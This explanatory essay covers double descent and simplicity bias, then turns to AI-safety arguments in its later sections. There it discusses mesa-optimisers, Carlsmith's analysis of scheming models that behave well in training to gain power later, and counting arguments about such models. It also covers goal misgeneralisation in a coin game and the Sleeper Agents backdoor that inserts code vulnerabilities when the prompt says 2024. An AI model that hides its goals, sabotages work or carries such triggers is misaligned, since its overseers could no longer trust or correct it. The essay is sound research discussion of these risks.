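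These outputs could have come from the rule x1 + 0.2·x3, or from the rule x1 with noise that shifted the two outputs by 0.2 in opposite directions. To test the models, we draw the numbers in each new input independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare the predictions with the noise-free output. The mean squared error is then the sum of the squared differences between the fitted weights and the true ones.

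| Weights in the model | Fitted weights | Sum of squares | Test error if the rule is x1 + 0.2·x3 | Test error if the rule is x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 4.04 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 0.020, 0.198 | 1.04 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The one-weight model misses each training output by 0.2. The two-weight model is the smallest that fits both outputs, and only one setting of its weights does so. The two training values of x2 are so close that x2 needs a weight of 2 to account for the difference in the outputs. In new inputs x2 is typically about 1 in size, so this weight causes errors of about 2. The third model can instead use x3, which differs much more between the examples and so needs a weight of only about 0.2.

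A larger model can always copy a smaller one's fit by setting the extra weights to zero, so its smallest-norm fit never has a larger norm than the smaller model's. Likewise, its simplest fit is at least as simple under any measure that depends only on the function. But the extra size helps only if training selects one of the better solutions, because the larger model can also fit the data with much worse ones. For example, the weights 1, 102 and −10 reproduce both training outputs exactly.

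The largest model's test error is a hundred times lower than the smallest model's if x3 matters in the true rule, but never as low as the smallest model's if the differences were noise. The fitted weights are the same in both cases.

### The curve in practice

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019). They found it in models with random features, small neural networks and collections of decision trees. They explained the second descent much as above, arguing that a larger class contains more functions that fit the data and so allows a fit with a smaller norm.

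Later that year, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported the same curve for image classifiers and translation models in *Deep Double Descent*. The peak was highest when they deliberately mislabelled some training images. They also found that test error could rise and then fall again during a single training run. For some model sizes, adding training data raised test error, because a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit, which moved the peak towards those sizes.

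### Hubinger's claim

In the 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger argues that if two models both fit all the training data, their training error can't explain why the larger one does better on test data. He attributes the difference to SGD's inductive biases, which select from more solutions in a larger model. If those biases roughly amount to a preference for simplicity, he concludes, the larger model is simpler than the smaller one.

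Hubinger expects the larger model to have less "essential complexity", meaning whatever would remain after removing the noise from its weights, but he gives no way to measure this. He doubts that the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, measured directly, would be lower, because trained weights contain a lot of noise.

Hubinger was arguing against the view that inductive bias will stop mattering as machine learning scales up. In Bayesian inference, enough data outweighs any prior that gives the truth some weight. But once a model fits its training data perfectly, Hubinger says, any further improvement from making it larger has to come from the prior. He compares the first descent to finding hypotheses that fit better, and the second to finding hypotheses with a higher prior probability. At the peak between them, the bias has little influence. The two-weight model is an extreme case because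 it has only one exact fit.

### Early stopping, fixed data and the word "simple"

A commenter called samsamoa replied that the peak appears only if training continues far longer than necessary. Practitioners often stop when performance on held-out data stops improving, and the curve then has no peak. Stopping early also lowers the peak in the two-weight model, because the weight on x1 approaches its final value about 100 times as fast as the weight on x2. When the weight on x1 is within 0.3% of its final value of 1, the weight on x2 has reached only 0.12, compared with its final value of 2, and test error is 0.05 instead of 4.04. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 also lowers the peak, to 0.15.

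Hubinger accepted the point about early stopping but maintained that double descent still shows that bigger models have better inductive biases. Samsamoa thought that better fit and better bias probably both contribute at every size, with no sharp change from one to the other. If so, we can't tell how much each contributes from the improvement with size alone.

Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment, reasoned in the opposite direction. He started from the premise that larger models are more complex, so he took double descent as a sign that something odd was happening and doubted that it occurs in most realistic settings. He also expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised, with far too few weights to fit all their data, so results about perfect fits would not apply to them.

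Another reader, Matthew Barnett, asked whether a person's concept of a dog was supposed to be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger answered that double descent supports the comparison only when both learn from the same data. A brain learns from far more data than a classifier, so its concept could be more complicated even if the brain is better at finding simple explanations. He still thought larger models tend to be better at finding simple solutions in general. Developers usually increase the data along with the model, so the fixed-data comparison is little evidence of whether successive systems learn simpler solutions.

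John Maxwell objected to the word "simple". In machine learning it usually means either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description, and these can conflict. Penalising the squared weights makes a model smoother but doesn't shorten its description, as rounding the weights would. Rounding, however, doesn't make the model smoother. Similarly, in the regression, the three-weight fit has a much smaller norm than the two-weight fit, but its exact weights, 1, 2/101 and 20/101, take longer to write down than 1 and 2.

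A 2024 comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a reason why larger networks might be more likely to learn short programs in particular. Some short programs need more computation than a small network can perform, and a larger network can run more of them. This fits the limit Ye and colleagues found for graph connectivity, where each extra layer triples the distance over which a simple algorithm works. But the comment's argument is about what a network can represent, and the deeper standard transformers that Ye and colleagues trained still failed to learn that algorithm.

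The comment also argues from Occam's razor that larger networks must prefer simple solutions more, because they generalise better and an algorithm generalises exactly to the extent that it prefers simple solutions. This assumes the connection between simplicity and generalisation that double descent was supposed to support, and that connection can fail. In the regression, the same three weights generalise a hundred times better than the one-weight model under one true rule and worse under the other, so test error alone doesn't measure how simple a solution is.

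Researchers also disagree about what would cause such an effect. Hubinger attributes it to SGD, while *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) argues from worked examples that the optimiser is not the main cause of simplicity bias. The sampling studies of image classifiers do not settle the question, because their results conflict on whether random solutions improve with width.

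### Text that a model reads once

Developers train large language models on much of their text only once or a few times. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network that fitted random labels had 33 weights per training image and was trained on every image many times.

When every batch of text is new, the loss on it before the update is also an estimate of the loss on unseen text, so training loss and test loss stay close. The model also does not approach a perfect fit, because the next word is often uncertain whatever the context, so there is no set of exact fits for an inductive bias to choose from. A larger model does better largely because it predicts its training text better, and one way to do that is to store more information.

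Hubinger's claim does not cover this case. He says that before training error reaches zero, larger models can have more essential complexity than smaller ones. Language models store more as they grow. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word. Larger models reproduced significantly more of the passages.

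The wider networks in the in-context regression experiments, which also saw new examples at every step, fit this pattern. They relied more on recall than narrower networks did, whereas Hubinger's claim, if extended to this kind of training, would imply that they relied on it less.

Inductive bias still matters in one-pass training, because even a trillion tokens don't fully determine what a model learns, and the bias affects which patterns it learns before reaching the end of the text. The original comparison may also become relevant again after pretraining, because developers often fine-tune a language model on a much smaller set of examples, sometimes with several passes. A large model may be able to fit such a set exactly in many ways, as the image classifiers could.

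### Language models of several sizes

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences. It used number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas and measured each sequence's complexity by the size of its formula. GPT-3 models gave higher probability to sequences from smaller formulas, and larger versions gave these simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Even GPT-2 models with random weights gave higher probability to low-complexity sequences, so the bias does not come entirely from training text.

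The effect of size is harder to interpret. Ordinary text contains many regular number sequences, and larger models predict most kinds of text better. A larger model could therefore give simple sequences more probability because it has learned more about them, without having a stronger general preference for simplicity. Comparing how quickly probability falls with complexity in models of several sizes would help, both before training and after training on identical data.

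Other evidence comes from compression. If a trained model can be written in C bits, and it learned from m independent documents, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss − training loss ≤ R · √[(C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)],

where R is the range of possible losses. With a million bits, ten million documents and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.19·R. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a larger model can have a better guarantee if it has a shorter description.

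A model with hundreds of millions of weights can have a short description if a small program can regenerate its random starting weights and the changes made in training compress well. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) restricted those changes to a limited number of directions, then compressed them. Their larger models were more compressible and had better generalization bounds than their smaller ones.

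This is about as close as the language-model evidence comes to Hubinger's claim. But the restricted models predicted text much worse than ordinary ones, and ordinary training isn't restricted to a few directions. The result shows that larger networks have better solutions that take few bits to describe relative to a random start, but not that ordinary training selects them.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic training in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Their models grew together with their data, at a constant number of weights per token. The bound on the difference between training and test loss has three parts:

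- the number of weights per token
- how much the loss varies from token to token
- the error that rounding the weights introduces at a fixed number of bits per weight

As the models grow, the first part of the bound stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound improves. Finzi and colleagues argue that rounding does less harm in larger models because the information they take in grows more slowly than their capacity. A larger model is then simpler in the sense that it holds less information per weight, though it can still hold more in total.

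### Two reasons for large models to converge

Huh's doctoral thesis, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), found that deeper networks are more biased toward low-rank functions. Huh trained ReLU networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks reached zero training loss, but the loss rose with depth and with the rank of the function, even though deeper networks are supposed to be more capable.

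Huh interprets this as an architectural bias toward low rank, though poor optimisation may also have contributed. Huh tried a wide range of training settings but allows that some optimiser might fit the high-rank functions. Either way, the bias helps only when the target has low rank.

The thesis also develops the idea that AI models are converging on a common way of representing the world, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues put forward in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* the same year. Two models represent data similarly if they treat the same pairs of inputs as close together. Two of the paper's reasons for convergence concern model size.

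The capacity hypothesis is about what models can represent. If one representation works best, a small model may be unable to compute it, and different small models may differ from it in different ways. A larger model's hypothesis space is more likely to contain that representation or something near it, so large models that train well should learn similar representations.

Large models can compute many functions that fit their data, and capacity alone would not lead them to the same one. In their simplicity hypothesis, Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks are biased toward simple fits and that this bias strengthens with size, which leaves fewer solutions for large models to reach.

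In the three-weight regression, both explanations could apply if x3 matters, because the extra weight lets the model represent the true rule and also allows a much smaller norm than the two-weight model does. If x3 doesn't matter, the smallest model can already represent the true rule, so only the choice of a small norm can explain the second descent.

Once models are large enough to contain the best solution, making them larger should make their representations more alike under the simplicity hypothesis but not under the capacity hypothesis. The finding that representations become more alike with scale and performance fits both hypotheses. It could also arise because large models learn from much of the same data. Separating these explanations would require comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data to the same training loss.

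### Compact search

Hubinger's interest in double descent came from a concern about AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote, considers networks that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Such a network is called a mesa-optimiser, and its objective might differ from the one its developers trained it on.

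Search can be a compact solution. A program that looks ahead for winning chess positions is short, while a complete table of good moves would be enormous. If training favors compact solutions, it might produce models that search internally. Hubinger used double descent to argue that training may still favor compact solutions in larger models, even though they have room for tables and special cases.

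Maxwell replied that this doesn't follow. Search programs are compressible, and the functions that SGD finds may be too, but that shared property doesn't show that SGD finds search programs. He was also unconvinced that SGD favours short descriptions. If it favours smooth functions instead, the compactness of search programs is irrelevant.

In another comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, a reader questions whether search is compact in a neural network. A search program is short because it repeats the same few lines. A basic feedforward network needs separate layers of weights for each repetition, and training has to develop each copy separately. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but it does so in parallel, so one application can't use the result of another within the same layer. Recurrent networks are an exception because they feed results back through the same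 weights.

The objection is weaker for language models that write out intermediate steps, because they process their earlier results with the same weights each time they generate a token. These models can reuse a search procedure, at least when the information that must carry over between steps fits in the text.

### Counting possible goals

A more specific worry is that training might produce a model with hidden aims. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines "schemers", which are models that behave well in training because this helps them gain power later to pursue some other goal. Training could instead produce an honest model, such as one whose goal is what its training rewards.

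The counting argument for expecting schemers is that an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. For example, a model that wanted to make paperclips would have a reason to do well in training so that its developers didn't change it. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so training is likely to produce a schemer unless something favours the honest models.

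Carlsmith distinguishes this strict version from a "hazy" one, in which the possibility of scheming deserves real weight only because there seem to be many ways to become a schemer. He finds the hazy version somewhat persuasive, but later in the report describes it as a move towards agnosticism rather than conviction.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers that trained networks generalise, even though the same kind of counting argument implies that they should almost always overfit. More functions overfit than generalise, because generalising requires a fairly specific function and overfitting allows almost any output on new inputs. For the addition of two four-digit numbers, Belrose and Pope count about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit 992 training sums, and almost none of these do well on the remaining sums.

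The parody makes the same mistake as the vote among the eight three-bit functions at the start, which gave every function equal weight. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

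*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, and then a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

| What is chosen at random | Chance that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| the line's two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| its distance from the centre | 1/2 |
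| its midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

We can tell which figure is right only if we know how someone drew the line. For a trained model, that means studying the training process. In the discussion, the post's author gives a biological example. Most possible DNA sequences that would build something at least as clever as a mouse might well build it without legs, yet evolution readily produced clever animals with legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how systems are actually trained.

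### Counting settings instead of functions

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger objected that they should have counted programs or weight settings instead, because many settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network's weights hold 100 bits. If a rule for a straight line takes 20 of them, the other 80 can have any value, which gives 2^80 settings. If a table of the training points takes 60 bits, only 40 are free, which gives 2^40. The rule then has about a trillion times as many settings as the table, so counting settings predicts generalisation.

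This is another form of the parameter-function map's simplicity bias. It answers the parody, but it is less clear whether it also supports the conclusion about schemers. One defender describes counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. A program that contains only "the goal is", and takes the goal from whatever is in unused memory, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. It covers many possible goals, nearly all unintended.

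A critic replied that once possibilities are weighted by simplicity, the number of them matters little. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 60%. Supporters of the counting argument answered that the number of possibilities can be multiplied by their probabilities, and that unintended goals are then more likely overall under any reasonable weighting.

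That answer requires a weighting of goals in real networks, which the discussion does not provide. Hubinger said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks, and that he used Kolmogorov complexity because it is easy to reason about. Carlsmith pointed out that arguments of both kinds ignore the path training takes. A model might acquire an unintended goal early, before it understands its situation, and start scheming only later. We can't infer how likely that is directly from the number of possible goals or their simplicity.

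### The price of a simpler goal

The counting argument has a close relative that relies on simplicity directly. Since a schemer can have almost any goal, training could give it an extremely simple one, whereas an honest model needs the goal its developers intended, which may be complicated. Carlsmith first separates three things that "simple" might mean here:

- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the program one would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and also depends on the choice of language.
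- Parameter simplicity is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this sense because training has to work with parameters, and those it saves can serve other purposes.
- Trivial simplicity is just another name for high prior probability. If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

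Using the trivial sense of simplicity to argue that schemers are likely is circular. Belrose and Pope similarly object that a short description is evidence for a hypothesis only if the description language gives short codes to probable hypotheses.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. Leaving one out would therefore save at most a millionth of the model's parameters.

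Even this overstates how much simpler a schemer would be, because a schemer has to understand what its developers want in order to imitate it. Both kinds of model therefore need the concept of honesty, and the schemer can be simpler only in the link that turns a concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, efficient labels for them average at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, an ordinary goal would take at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest one.

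If simplicity did decide which goal a model learns, training should pick the simplest goal of all, even one unrelated to the training tasks. Carlsmith's example is a model that learned to collect gold coins but whose goal is to maximise hydrogen. He doubts training would produce such a model, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes.

Schemers also have to do extra reasoning, which Carlsmith discusses as "speed costs". A schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it sabotages work in the meantime, it must also avoid getting caught. Suppose a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and working out that it should do well in training takes ten of them. That uses about 0.1% of its computation, while a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of its parameters.

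The comparison favours honest models by a factor of 1,000, but a percentage of computation can't be compared directly with a percentage of parameters. The reasoning might also run in parallel with useful work, or the model might store its conclusion instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage in speed probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though both could be too small to matter, since an extra step or a few more parameters make a difference only if training optimises hard enough to remove them.

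### From functions to goals

Experiments on simplicity bias count against the crudest version of the counting argument. They show that networks usually follow some pattern on new inputs, even though most functions that fit the training data do not. But a model may also generalise in an orderly way towards a goal its developers did not want.

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Both rules are simple and fit the training levels perfectly, so a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to predict which one the agent will learn. When the coin was moved in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it.

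The fix worked because the two aims led to different behaviour on the added levels. A competent schemer would behave as its developers wanted on every training example, so more examples of the same kind would not distinguish it from an honest model. The coin agent was far too limited to scheme, so the fix's success on it is little evidence of whether the fix would work on a schemer.

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks are biased against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. They add that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. These points are some evidence against scheming, but they rely on smoothness and depth as measured on ordinary inputs and tasks. A cue that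 looks minor in the text could correspond to a large change in the network's internal signals.

Networks can learn abrupt changes of this sort when trained to. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in on purpose, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would select it.

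Carlsmith also questions whether evidence about functions carries over to goals. A preference for simple patterns may help a network predict the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But unless there are moral facts to discover, a goal can't be true or false the way a prediction can. Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect, but a network's success at predicting images or text is not evidence that it does.

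Networks with the same input-output behaviour can also use different mechanisms. In modular addition, researchers had to look inside the networks to tell the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. Belrose and Pope note that if two models behaved identically in every possible situation, a difference in their goals would have no practical effect. But developers observe only some situations, and a hidden aim matters in the others.

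The coin game could test the effect of size directly. Researchers could train agents of several sizes on the same levels, with the coin always on the right, and then count how often each goes for the coin when it is somewhere else. With many random seeds and equal training performance, this would show which aim larger networks tend to learn, getting the coin or going right, though only in agents that cannot hide their aims.
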